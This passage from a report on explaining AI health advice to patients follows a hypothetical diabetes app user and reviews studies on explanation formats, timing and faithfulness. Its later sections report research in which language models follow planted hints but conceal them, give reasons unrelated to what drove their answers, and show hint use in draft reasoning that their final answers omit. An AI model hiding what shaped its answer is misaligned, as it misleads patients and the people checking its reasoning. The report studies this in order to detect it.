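Some tools choose their recommendations by rules, so stating the rule explains the recommendation accurately. In the chronic pain app, six ergonomists and prevention advisers, together with a physiotherapy researcher, wrote rules that link what users report during a flare-up to one of 39 short modules. For example, a user who is frustrated and stops all activity gets a mindfulness exercise for the frustration and advice to take a short break before carrying on more gently.

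In *Explainable Clinical Decision Support* (2022), Van Woensel, Scioscia and colleagues describe EXPLAIN, a framework they are building to turn such rules into text for patients with long-term illnesses. They hypothesise that the explanations will teach patients about their illness and change their habits over time. *Explainable AI Meets Persuasiveness* (2020) offers some support. Its system checks what people eat against diet rules and, when someone breaks one, fills in a sentence template that describes the behaviour and its consequences. In a pilot with a mobile app, these messages helped users keep to the rules better than plain notifications did.

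Other tools learn the rules after scoring the options. *A Framework for Explainable Multi-purpose Virtual Assistants* (Buzcu, Pannatier and colleagues, 2024) describes a nutrition chatbot that scores each recipe on how healthy it is for the user and how well it fits their preferences. A second program then labels recipes as recommended, neutral or not recommended and fits a decision tree to the labels. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a recipe's protein exceeds some amount. The three most important features in the tree go into a ready-made sentence. This sentence reads like a rule, but it describes the tree, which only approximates the scoring, so it can be wrong about an individual recipe.

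Forty-four volunteers tried the chatbot and accepted 76 of its 130 recommendations (58%). They accepted 70% of recipes after asking for more explanation, 73% after asking for the cooking steps, and 73% after asking for a picture. People who ask for anything are probably interested already, so the explanations may not have caused the higher acceptance rate.

The users' reasons for rejecting recipes also support this. They complained 36 times about the food, such as disliking or not having an ingredient, and only five times about the explanation. In interviews, some wanted less about health and more about convenience, while others liked the health details. The volunteers rated how satisfactory the explanations were at 3.6 out of 5 on average, but it is hard to know whether that is good without a comparison group.

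Rules are good for explaining when something happens. From the rule "If your forecast is above your target, the app suggests a walk or a smaller portion", Ana can see why she got a message tonight and none yesterday. But rules have a sharp cutoff. A forecast of 181 triggers advice and a forecast of 179 doesn't, although her chance of going above 180 is nearly the same (52% and 48%). The rule also can't explain the forecast itself, because the forecast wasn't produced by a short rule.

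Rules are the right form for safety advice. Clinicians can read and approve Ana's advice about lows in advance, and the app then gives it in the same words every time.

### Language-model explanations: writing reasons in prose

A language model writes its reasons one piece of text at a time, each a likely continuation of its instructions and the conversation so far. What it writes about Ana's dinner therefore depends on what the app puts into those instructions. The model can put the forecast and the attribution into words if the instructions contain them. But if it is given only "Ana's forecast is 205, suggest a walk and explain why", it has to draw its reasons from general knowledge, and they may have nothing to do with the calculation.

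The chatbot in the heart-risk study shows a more careful arrangement. The language model does not estimate the risk itself but calls other programs as tools:

1. A filter checks the user's message for harmful requests and attempts to manipulate the model.
2. The prediction model calculates the risk.
3. The counterfactual search finds changes that would lower it.
4. A language model judges whether these changes are practical for this patient.
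5. The chatbot explains the chosen change and answers follow-up questions.

Bhattacharya and colleagues found no invented or harmful answers in the 34 participants' conversations. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if one conversation in 20 produced such an answer, there would be about a 17% chance of finding none in 34 conversations.

Prose is the most flexible of the five forms. It can answer questions that no chart or rule anticipates, such as "What does 205 mean?" or "What if I'm eating at my sister's?", and it can put the output of any other form into a sentence. Its drawbacks are that both right and wrong reasons were persuasive in earlier experiments, and that it is hard to know whether the reasons are true, which a later section discusses.

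*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) gives an example of this difficulty. David asks a travel assistant why it chose a destination for his weekend away, and it replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those facts shaped the choice or whether the assistant used them afterwards to construct a plausible reason. An app that remembers Ana's earlier chats could give her the same kind of answer about her dinner.

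For Ana, the app should therefore give the language model a finished set of facts and let it change only the wording. The model might write, "Rice usually raises your glucose, and tonight's portion is large. Eating half would probably keep you below 180." A maker that doesn't trust the model to keep to the facts can use a template with blanks for the portion and the numbers.

### Wording the options

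The most useful evidence on wording comes from a study of recipe recommendations. In *Exploring the Effects of Natural Language Justifications in Food Recommender Systems*, Musto, Starke and colleagues (2021) offered about 500 Americans three pairs of recipes. Each pair contained a popular recipe and a healthier one, with nothing on the screen to show which was which. One group saw only the recipes, another read a separate sentence about each recipe, and a third read a text comparing the two.

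| Text shown with the recipes | How often people chose the healthier recipe |
|---|---|
| None | 38.1% |
| Separate text for each | 42.7% |
| Comparison of the two | 51.1% |

Comparing the recipes made a significant difference to people's choices, but describing the dish did not. Comparing health risks worked best, multiplying the odds of a healthy choice by about 2.7, and comparing nutrients multiplied them by about 2.4. Surprisingly, pointing out that the healthier recipe was less popular also made people more likely to choose it.

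*Tell me why* (Trattner, 2024) reports the same experiment and adds a stricter one, in which 504 people saw each pair twice, the second time with a comparison. The comparisons led to significantly healthier choices for first courses. The most effective ones covered nutrients, health risks, health benefits and the user's lifestyle.

The participants were paid 50 cents to choose recipes on a screen, and did not have to cook or eat them. The texts also explain less than they seem to. Musto and colleagues call them justifications because the program that wrote them had no information about how the recommender had picked the recipes. It filled templates from a store of about 150 facts about food, choosing at random among those that fitted. Some of the resulting advice was strange, such as a sample text suggesting that the saturated fat in a pasta dish could help a stressed user by improving their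 energy supply. Templates control the wording, but someone still has to read the combined text.

Ana's app can compare her options without trying to persuade her. "Half the rice: about a 7 in 10 chance of staying below 180" means more to her next to "All the rice: about a 1 in 10 chance" than it does alone. The comparison should include the option the app doesn't recommend, because she may decide that tonight's dinner is worth a high reading.

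### Reading level, length and pictures

Patients cannot use an explanation if they do not understand its words. Mathur and Desai contrast a chart label, "prior admissions = +0.78", with a sentence that an automated system might write instead, "Your past hospital visits were the strongest factor in this prediction." The sentence leaves out the number, which few patients could use.

Readability formulas offer a rough check. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

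grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "Carbohydrate load was the principal contributor to your predicted postprandial glucose elevation" has 12 words and 29 syllables, which puts it at a reading grade of about 18, beyond a first university degree. A plainer version, "The rice is the main reason your sugar will probably go too high tonight", has 14 words but only 19 syllables, and its reading grade is about 6.

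The readability formula counts syllables and doesn't measure what the reader knows. "A 7 in 10 chance" scores as easy, but using it takes some skill with numbers. Words that look familiar can also confuse readers. One user of the restaurant app, faced with pasta in Alfredo sauce, asked "how the hell do I know what Alfredo sauce is?" Only readers can find such problems, so the formula should be a first check before patients see the text.

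#### Text, pictures or both

Szymanski and colleagues tested picture and text explanations with 262 people who had had chronic pain for at least three months. Participants first used the app with either a text or a picture explanation, and then with both. The text described how the user's answers led to the recommendation, for example that negative emotions increase the perception of pain and that mindfulness can reduce them. The picture was a simplified feature attribution that showed the themes in the user's answers and highlighted those that most influenced the recommendation.

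Most people preferred the picture and text together, including 84% of those who started with the picture and 74% of those who started with text. Adding text to a picture therefore seems to help more than adding a picture to text. People described the text as more informative and the picture as quicker to scan and more engaging. However, the combination scored significantly higher only on usefulness, and not on trust, transparency, persuasiveness or satisfaction.

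People who enjoy thinking problems through trusted the combination of formats slightly less than a single format. All participants saw the combination last, so practice with the app may have affected the comparison. The study also did not measure understanding, and Szymanski and colleagues note that lay people sometimes prefer formats that they misread.

*Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), a later article on the same app, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It describes three rounds of development. The first checked the app and its recommendations with 282 people. In the second, 11 people compared six formats, strongly preferred feature importance and had problems with formats that highlighted negative emotions. The third compared single and combined formats with 262 people and found that the combination significantly raised all five ratings. The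 matching numbers and design suggest that this third round is the study Szymanski and colleagues reported earlier, when they found a gain only in usefulness. Both versions support combining text with a picture, but a maker shouldn't count on gains in trust.

The finding about negative emotions matters for illnesses that people blame themselves for. An attribution that highlights "large portion" in red may feel like a reproach, while an outline around the rice in Ana's photo gives her the same information. The outline also shows her exactly what the app identified as rice.

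### Layers of detail

Ana's dinner text from an earlier section is 99 words long, which is a lot to read if she sees it every evening at dinner. Szymanski and colleagues suggest progressive disclosure, showing the essentials at once and the rest when the user asks. The restaurant app did this by putting a recommendation on the first screen, then showing reasons when the user pressed the "why" button and notes on the method when they pressed a question mark.

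Layers work only for information that people can safely miss. Most novices in the heart-risk study never opened the charts, so a warning on the second layer will reach few of the people who need it. Ana's first layer therefore keeps every warning and loses words elsewhere:

> Is this rice? Your glucose will probably go above 180 tonight, mainly because of the rice. If you eat half the rice, you have about a 7 in 10 chance of staying below 180. If you eat all of it and then walk for 15 minutes, the chance is about even. If you take insulin or another drug that can cause lows, your care plan comes first. This forecast isn't reliable if you have been drinking.

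That is about a third shorter. A second layer, behind a "Why?" button, would show her the outlined photo, the amounts for rice, hour and sleep, and the count of her last eight rice dinners. Another button would open the disclosures about how the forecast works and who made it. The app could let her choose to see the second layer every time, because some people want the detail. Two of the nutrition chatbot's users had turned explanations off and then asked for one before accepting a recipe.

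### Explanation as dialogue

Mathur and Desai argue that layers don't go far enough. In their view, researchers treat an explanation as something to show people before measuring their reactions, but people increasingly get explanations in conversation. The whole exchange then matters, including its tone, its pace and what happens when the user doesn't understand.

Mathur and Desai make their case with scenarios adapted from earlier studies. Margaret, aged 72, uses a medication app that flags something for her to raise with her doctor. When she asks what she said that prompted this, the app answers with accurate fatigue counts, average blood pressure and an adherence score. She reads the answer twice, puts the phone down and doesn't mention it at her next appointment. Mathur and Desai suggest giving the figures over several turns, inviting questions and adapting the language to how much she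 has understood before. In another scenario, a tutoring system gives a student the same explanation three times without addressing what she has misunderstood.

Mathur and Desai are convincing about what goes wrong when a first explanation fails. Ana may well have a question that no designer foresaw, and repeating the explanation in the same words won't help her. But they offer scenarios and open questions, with no experiment showing that dialogue improves decisions.

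In the heart-risk study, experienced users asked detailed questions and novices seldom did. Participants in an early test asked for suggested opening questions, but only four of the 34 people in the final study used them. An explanation that depends on the user asking the right question will work best for experienced users, who need it least. Pacing also has a drawback, because Margaret may stop after the first of four messages and Ana has only a few minutes before she eats.

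The first message should make sense on its own, with conversation kept for exceptions. If Ana replies that she doesn't want to leave half the rice, the app can run the forecast again with a quarter less rice and a 10-minute walk. That also comes to about 170, if the two effects can be added together. The new figure has to come from the forecasting model, because a language model would give a number even if none had been calculated. If Ana asks the same thing twice, the app should try a different explanation, perhaps using her own past dinners instead of the odds.

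### Matching the form to the question

The table lists the questions from the previous section's checklist and a few from this one. The pairings follow from how each form works, and no study has compared all five forms on patients' own questions.

| Ana's question | Form to use | What to guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Why is my forecast high? | Feature attribution, in one sentence about the largest input | Reading the amount as what she would gain by changing it |
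| What can I do now? | Counterfactual explanation, with at least two options and their odds | Suggestions that are unsafe or only just reach the target |
| What if I can't do that? | A new counterfactual search without the option she has ruled out | A figure that the forecasting model didn't produce |
| Has this happened before? | Example-based explanation, counting all similar dinners | A few dinners picked because they agree with the forecast |
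| Why am I getting this message now? | Rule-based explanation | A rule learned afterwards that isn't the real trigger |
| When should I call someone? | Rule-based explanation that clinicians have approved | Wording that changes from one day to the next |
| What does 205 mean? | Language-model explanation, or a fixed text | General facts that sound like reasons for tonight's advice |
| How sure is the app, what does it leave out and who says so? | Disclosure | Warnings hidden behind a button |

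## Deciding when to show the explanation

An explanation can help Ana decide what to do about tonight's rice, or help her judge a plate of rice next month without the app. Both matter, because people with diabetes make most of their food decisions alone and won't photograph every meal. But the two aims can conflict. Advice that comes with a reason is quick to use, but if Ana always gets the answer first, she has little reason to work it out herself.

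Designers have five main options. On a night when the forecast is 205, they would look like this:

| Option | What Ana sees |
|---|---|
| Advice and reason at once | "Eat half the rice. It is the main reason your forecast is high." |
| Help on request | A button marked "See the app's suggestion" |
| Her own answer first | "What would you change?", then the app's advice and reason |
| Reason without advice | "Rice raises your glucose more when you eat it late." |
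| Contrast | "Many people would go for a walk. Halving the rice lowers your forecast more, by 35 instead of 27." |

### Catching the app's mistakes

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people catch more of an AI's errors if they have to think before they see its answer. They showed 199 people photos of meals online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient, as Ana's app might if it misread her photo.

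The ordinary designs showed the advice and reasons immediately. Three others made people think first. One showed the AI's help only when the person clicked a button, one asked for the person's own answer before showing the help, and one made the person wait 30 seconds.

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who saw its help at once found the main source of carbohydrates only 8% of the time. The think-first designs raised this to 27%, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. The think-first designs also cut the share who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%.

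Across all meals, the two kinds of design did about equally well, at 56% and 57%. The think-first designs did 19 points better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse when it was right, and the averages imply a loss of about 5 points. Making people think first therefore helps overall only if the AI is right less than about 80% of the time. This estimate is rough, but it suggests asking people to think first only in doubtful cases. The warning from Ana's app is right 67% of the time at a forecast of 189 and much more often at 205. Asking her a question before giving the advice makes more sense at 189, especially if she has information the app lacks, such as that she went for a run.

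The three think-first designs did not differ significantly, so a maker might pick the button because it is the easiest to build. The button in this experiment hid the advice as well as the reasons, so the result doesn't support a "Why?" button beside visible advice, like the one in Ana's app. During the 30-second wait, participants saw a message claiming that the AI was processing the image. A real app that invented such a delay would be deceiving its users.

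#### Who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored high, the think-first designs cut the share following wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among low scorers, the drop from 50% to 37% was not significant. Low scorers started at a lower rate because they made more mistakes of their own, so their answers matched the AI's less often, not because they were better at spotting bad advice.

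When the AI was wrong, the two groups improved about equally at finding the main source of carbohydrates (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, only the high scorers improved significantly. They also liked and trusted the think-first designs less than the ordinary ones, even though they benefited more from them. A maker who chose the design users said they preferred would probably pick the one that lets more errors through.

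### Learning to do without the advice

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured what people remember. Their participants saw pairs of meals and said which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, came up in three questions: one before any help, one with help and one afterwards. The AI was always right. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

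gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who goes from 50% to 67% has a gain of about 0.34. If a score fell, they divided by the score before instead.

Each of three experiments compared one way of giving AI help with two kinds of feedback that people got after answering without AI. One kind was only a verdict ("Correct" or "Not quite"), and the other added a one-sentence reason.

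| AI help in the experiment | People | Gain with AI help | Gain with the verdict alone | Gain with the verdict and a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and reason at once | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then advice and reason | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Reason without advice | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while the help was available, but only people who got a reason without advice learned more than those who got a bare verdict. They had to work out the answer from the reason, whereas the others could copy the AI's answer. The result held when Gajos and Mamykina repeated the experiment with 270 new people. People who scored high on need for cognition learned more from the reasons (0.39) than those who scored low (0.26).

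One weakness of the experiment is that arrows on the screen pointed to the reason in the reason-only design but to the answer in the other two, which may have drawn attention to the reasons. People also answered the last questions within minutes of the lesson, so the experiment didn't test what they remembered a month later. And because the AI never made a mistake, the experiment can't show what happens when the reason is wrong.

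The last column may be the most useful for Ana. Giving the reason after the answer, along with the verdict, taught people well in all three experiments, and the need-for-cognition groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned from it. Ana's sensor provides a verdict after each meal, so the app can teach her after dinner without making her solve a puzzle before she eats. Her verdict is noisier than a quiz answer, though. If she halves the rice and peaks at 176, the smaller portion probably helped, but one evening doesn't prove it.

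### Comparing her choice with the app's

A reason may also fail to teach because it answers the wrong question. Someone who expected a different answer wants to know why theirs is worse. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built explanations around the difference between the AI's answer and the one the person probably expected. Unlike counterfactual explanations, these compare two possible answers to the same question.

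In one study, 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. For a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended pilates. A second model, trained on lay people's earlier choices, predicted that many would pick resistance training. The software identified how the two exercises differed, and GPT-4 used the difference to explain that resistance training builds more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

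Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with AI help (except for one group that had none), then five more alone. The AI was right about 71% of the time. On the last five questions, people scored 47% if they had seen explanations contrasting the AI's choice with the one they were predicted to make, 39% if they had seen ordinary one-sided reasons, and 32% if they had had no AI. The difference between the last two groups was not significant. Another group chose first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They scored 43%, significantly more than people without AI but not significantly more than those who read one-sided reasons.

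Contrasts did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people in every group followed it 54% to 59% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues point out that the alternative shown in those cases was even worse than the AI's choice, so the comparison could only make the AI look good. Ana's app should always offer the option of eating the meal as planned, because that is the right choice whenever the forecast is far too high.

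People also felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI when it criticised a choice they had just made than when they saw the contrast before choosing. How competent they felt was unrelated to how much they had learned. After seeing contrasts with their predicted choices, people high in actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to weigh views that conflict with their own, scored 52%, compared with 42% for people low in it.

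The case for asking Ana first is therefore weaker than it looks. Asking first reduced how often people followed wrong advice in the carbohydrate experiment but not in the exercise one, and it produced no measurable learning in the meal quiz. Physicians in the skin-photo experiment resisted wrong advice better when they had formed their own view first, but they had training to draw on.

### Forecasts and goals in daily life

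These participants had nothing at stake in the meals or exercises they chose. Mamykina's research group has also studied people with diabetes, for whom glucose predictions and food advice have consequences. *Offline and online data assimilation for real-time blood glucose forecasting* (2017) reports on earlier work in which people with diabetes and experienced diabetes educators predicted how meals would affect glucose. Both groups' predictions were inconsistent and often far from the measured value. Ana would probably struggle to guess a number. An easier question, such as whether tonight's peak will be higher or lower than Monday's, requires the same thinking and is less likely to embarrass her.

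*Personal Health Oracle* (2019) describes a trial of GlucOracle, an app that forecasts glucose after a meal from a person's own records. Its users came from an online diabetes community, whose members knew a lot about diabetes and technology, and from a poor community where literacy was low and few people had much experience with apps. Both groups found the forecasts useful for adjusting their current meal and planning later ones. The study left open when forecasts should appear and in what form.

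GlucoGoalie, from the same group, suggests a nutrition goal instead of commenting on each meal. In a Columbia University thesis, Mitchell describes how the system uses machine learning to find patterns in a person's records and expert rules to turn them into goals. According to *From Reflection to Action*, people with type 2 diabetes found the goals understandable and practical, and over four weeks of daily use, the suggestions added to what they were discovering for themselves. A goal reduces the need for explanations. Ana could read a full explanation once, when she chooses a goal such as smaller portions of rice at late dinners, then get only reminders.

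Recent field trials show that automated coaching can work, but they provide little evidence about explanations. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes a large randomised trial in adults with prediabetes. According to the Timmerman Report, about 32% of participants in both the AI-led and human-led groups met the combined targets for weight, activity and blood glucose. Researchers quoted in the same report said the app's algorithm learned which prompts, timing and content each user engaged with most.

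An algorithm like this could also decide when to explain, but engagement is a poor goal for it, because people may open a message and learn nothing from it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained software to choose the kind of help for each person and situation. The software consistently improved the accuracy of people's decisions, but improved their learning only in some cases. In a six-week pilot with people whose type 1 diabetes was already well controlled, *Feasibility of a semiautomated, individualized coaching intervention for glycemic management* found more messaging and higher satisfaction but no significant difference in glucose.

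### The cost of explaining every time

*Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small screens. Explanations helped people understand the recommendations but made them slower to act, and unstructured text added more than twice as much time as structured text. People were less satisfied with the recommendations when an adaptive version showed the explanation only some of the time than when structured text was always visible. They may dislike not knowing when an explanation will appear, so Ana's app should follow a pattern she can predict.

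Repetition is a bigger problem than length. Ana's shortened dinner text has 76 words. If the app sent a similar text at every meal, she would read about 1,600 words a week, most of them the same. She would soon stop reading and miss the one evening when the text contains something new. This is explanation fatigue, and it affects warnings most because they change least. In Mathur and Desai's scenario of Margaret and her medication app, the app has weeks of past conversations with her, but none of them affect how it explains its summary. Ana's app should at least record which reasons it has already given her.

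### When advice comes first

If Ana's glucose falls to a dangerous level, the app should tell her what to do and explain why later. Low glucose can impair her thinking, so she may struggle to follow an explanation. Acting at once is also safer, because responding to a false alarm means eating some sugar she didn't need, while stopping to question a correct one could lead to her passing out.

Software can raise some of these alarms early. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Childhood Obesity* mentions a program that predicts low glucose up to 30 minutes ahead. *Alerting Type 2 Diabetics of Nocturnal Hypoglycemia Risk*, a small university project, recommends colour and simple visuals with a few words or numbers for the screen. The same order suits a reading so high that, under her care plan, Ana should call someone. It also suits any rule her clinicians have set, since she isn't supposed to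 work out a new answer at the table.

### Ana's week

An app doesn't need to show a message for every meal. *Trial protocol for the study of recommendation system DiaCompanion* describes an app for women with diabetes in pregnancy that chooses its pop-up according to whether the predicted glucose is above 7.0 mmol/L (126 mg/dL). Ana's app can use her own target in the same way and also consider what she has already read. In this plan, Monday's dinner is the one from the earlier sections, and one of her drugs can cause low blood glucose.

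| Moment | What the app shows | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, late dinner with rice, forecast 205 | The full 76-word text, with the "Why?" button | The forecast is well above her target, and this is the first such dinner of the week. |
| Tuesday, three meals, forecasts about 150 | Nothing unless she opens the app | Her chance of going above 180 is about 7% at each meal. |
| Wednesday, the same plate at her usual hour after a good night's sleep, forecast 189 | A question, then a contrast with Monday | The app is less certain, and the similar meal lets her see what the hour changes. |
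| Thursday, Monday's plate, hour and short sleep again, forecast 205 | A short reminder | She read the full reason three days ago. |
| Friday evening, sensor at 64 and falling | An instruction only; the likely cause on Saturday morning | She needs to act now and can learn from it the next day. |
| Saturday, a family birthday | Nothing except danger alerts | She has told the app that she will eat what she likes. |
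| Sunday morning | Reasons without advice | She has time to think, and no plate in front of her. |

On Wednesday the app first asks whether the plate is rice and whether the peak will be higher than Monday's forecast, lower or about the same. Ana taps "about the same" and reads:

> It will probably be lower, at 189 instead of 205, because you're eating earlier and slept longer, but that is still above 180. Eating half the rice or walking for 15 minutes would each give you about an 8 in 10 chance of staying below 180, compared with about 1 in 3 if you do neither. If you take insulin or another drug that can cause lows, your care plan comes first. This forecast isn't reliable if you have been drinking.

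The text states the difference without calling her answer wrong, because people disliked criticism of a choice they had just made. Once a week is a guess at how often she would tolerate the question.

Thursday's reminder keeps the photo check and both warnings but cuts the rest to 49 words:

> Is this rice? It looks like Monday's plate, so your blood sugar will probably go above 180. If you eat half the rice, you have about a 7 in 10 chance of staying below that. If you eat all of it and take a 15-minute walk, the chance is about even. If you take insulin or another drug that can cause lows, your care plan comes first. These estimates aren't reliable after alcohol.

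Friday's alert needs only two sentences: "Your glucose is 64 and falling. Take the fast-acting sugar in your care plan now."

The morning after each rice dinner, the app shows the measured glucose peak beside the forecast with a one-sentence reason, like the feedback that worked in the meal quiz. On Sunday it lists the week's peaks, tells her that rice raises her glucose more late in the evening, and asks her to choose which nights to have rice next week. If she finds choosing tedious, as people who dislike effortful thinking might, she can ask for a suggestion.

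Under this plan the app sends nine messages, compared with 21 if it commented on every meal. As Ana gets better at the Wednesday question, the app can shorten the rice messages further. It should show the full text again when her medication or target changes, or when she returns to the app after some weeks away.

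## Checking that the explanation is true and states its limits

A well-timed message helps Ana only if it is true. Suppose her app tells her one evening: "Go for a walk, because you slept badly. It will bring your peak down to 178." This could be wrong in three ways. Her sleep may not have affected the app's suggestion. The walk may lower her peak less than the app predicts, if the people in its training data also ate smaller dinners on the evenings when they walked. Or she may have slept well, but her watch's battery ran out and it recorded a short night. An explanation can pass a check for one of these mistakes and still contain another.

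### Testing whether the reason produced the advice

Nobody can tell from reading an explanation whether it gives the real reason for the advice, because an invented reason can sound just as sensible. Testers therefore change an input, run the tool again and check whether the advice changes.

Suppose the maker of Ana's app collects 20 messages that suggested a walk or a smaller portion, with reasons written by a language model. Eighteen of them mention short sleep. The maker then discovers that a software fault recorded all those nights as two hours too short, corrects the sleep data and reruns the app. The advice changes in only 2 of the 20 cases, so at least 16 of the 18 messages gave short sleep as a reason for advice that the user would have received anyway. Because the sample is small, the true share of cases in which sleep changes the advice could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, but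 even 32% is far below the 90% of messages that mention it.

Short sleep adds 5 mg/dL to Ana's forecast, so Monday's 205 would have been 200 after a normal night. That is still above her target, so the app would still have suggested less rice. Short sleep can change the advice only when the forecast, including the extra 5 mg/dL, is between 180 and 185. On Monday the app could truthfully have told Ana "Short sleep raised your forecast a little", but not "Eat less rice because you slept badly." Testers should therefore record changes in both the forecast and the advice.

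Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn this comparison into a score. For each fact in a question, they measure how far the model's answers shift when they change that fact, and how often its explanations mention it. The score is the correlation between the two. It is near 1 if the explanations mention the influential facts most, and near 0 if mentions and influence are unrelated. With invented figures for the other two inputs, the 20 messages might look like this:

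| Input | Messages that mention it | Cases where correcting it changes the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Portion of rice | 12 | 17 |
| Late hour | 5 | 4 |
| Short sleep | 18 | 2 |

The correlation is −0.08, so users can learn almost nothing from the messages about what drove the advice. Three inputs are too few for a stable score, so Matton and colleagues pool results across many questions.

Two things can spoil such a test. A language model may give different advice on the same data, so the maker should also rerun the 20 cases with nothing changed. If the advice still changes in 2 of them, sleep has no measurable effect. Also, either of two inputs may be enough to trigger the same advice. Suppose another user's forecast would be 175, but a late hour and a short night each add 8, making 191. Correcting either one leaves 183 and the same advice, while correcting both returns the forecast to 175,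 where no advice is needed. Testers who change one input at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026), a review, similarly warns that feature attribution results can depend on time lags and on correlations between inputs.

### What tests of language models have found

Matton and colleagues scored how faithfully three models explained their answers to 30 medical exam questions. GPT-3.5 got 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, all with wide margins of error. One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused hospital meals. Claude's answers were influenced most by the detail that she arrived alert and oriented, but Claude never mentioned this in its explanations. It cited her vital signs and refusal of treatment in almost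 all of them, though these had much less effect on its answers.

Later models did not clearly do better. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question behind each step. The researchers blanked out the quotations one at a time, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test on six models, two of them specialised in medicine. Removing a clinical fact the model had cited changed the answer 23% of the time.

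These figures are low partly because of weaknesses in the test. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one may change nothing even if the model used it. Bolla and colleagues found that the cited facts mattered less when the answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). They suspect that models reach right answers by shortcuts, but easy questions with many clues would produce the same pattern. The cited facts also tended to matter less when a model answered a question more consistently over repeated attempts. But an answer that varies between attempts will sometimes change by chance after a removal, which makes the cited facts look more influential than they are.

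Planting a hint in the question avoids most of these problems because the tester knows what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Patients often give hints too. If Ana writes, "My sister says rice is fine if you eat it slowly," a chatbot might agree with her sister and justify the answer with physiology.

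Makers can catch more of this by reading the draft reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in 498 general exam questions for 12 models that anyone can download. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. *Lie to Me* also notes that such rates can shift by about 13 percentage points depending on how the same cases are classified. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compared the drafts with the answers that users see. In 55% of the cases where a model followed a wrong hint, the draft contained words about the hint and the answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5% of cases. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked", so paraphrases could have gone unnoticed in either text. In 12% of cases neither text contained the keywords, so reading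 drafts doesn't catch everything.

#### The case for models' own explanations

An explanation can omit something important and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on data about diabetes, heart disease and several subjects outside health. Other models saw a tested model's decision about one person and predicted its decision about a similar person, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. Removing 30% of the errors, for example, would raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%.

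The similar people came from real records and differed in up to two features, so this test avoids the problem with changing one input at a time. However, in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people predict what a model would do and made them more confident. That confidence is a risk when the explanation is misleading.

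The app's maker can use this test too. Someone who reads tonight's explanation should be able to predict what the app will advise for a smaller plate of rice, or for the same plate after a good night's sleep. If people who read the sleep messages expect the advice to disappear after a good night's sleep, the messages have misled them.

#### Building the check into the tool

A maker can also keep the language model from doing the reasoning. *SSMCGM-Stream* (Isaac and Patel, 2026) describes a glucose-forecasting model with a chatbot that puts its results into words. A fixed program blocks any reply that contains an insulin dose, a number that the forecasting model did not produce, or an action it did not endorse. Without this check, the smaller language models made up numbers in 14% to 16% of the tests for invented numbers. The check also blocked 25% of legitimate replies from the smallest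 language model and 8% or less from the larger ones.

Isaac and Patel call the result "faithful by construction", but that holds only for what the program checks. "Your forecast is 205 because you slept badly" would pass because the number is correct, even if the reason is wrong. *NEURON* (2026) describes a clinical system that also compares its written explanations with feature attributions. The factors in those explanations accounted for 94% of the total attribution. This measure detects missing factors but not unnecessary ones, since a text that listed every input would score 100%. Ana's app therefore also needs a limit on which inputs a message can cite, such as a rule that a message may name an input as the main reason only if that input has the largest attribution.

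### When the app may write "because"

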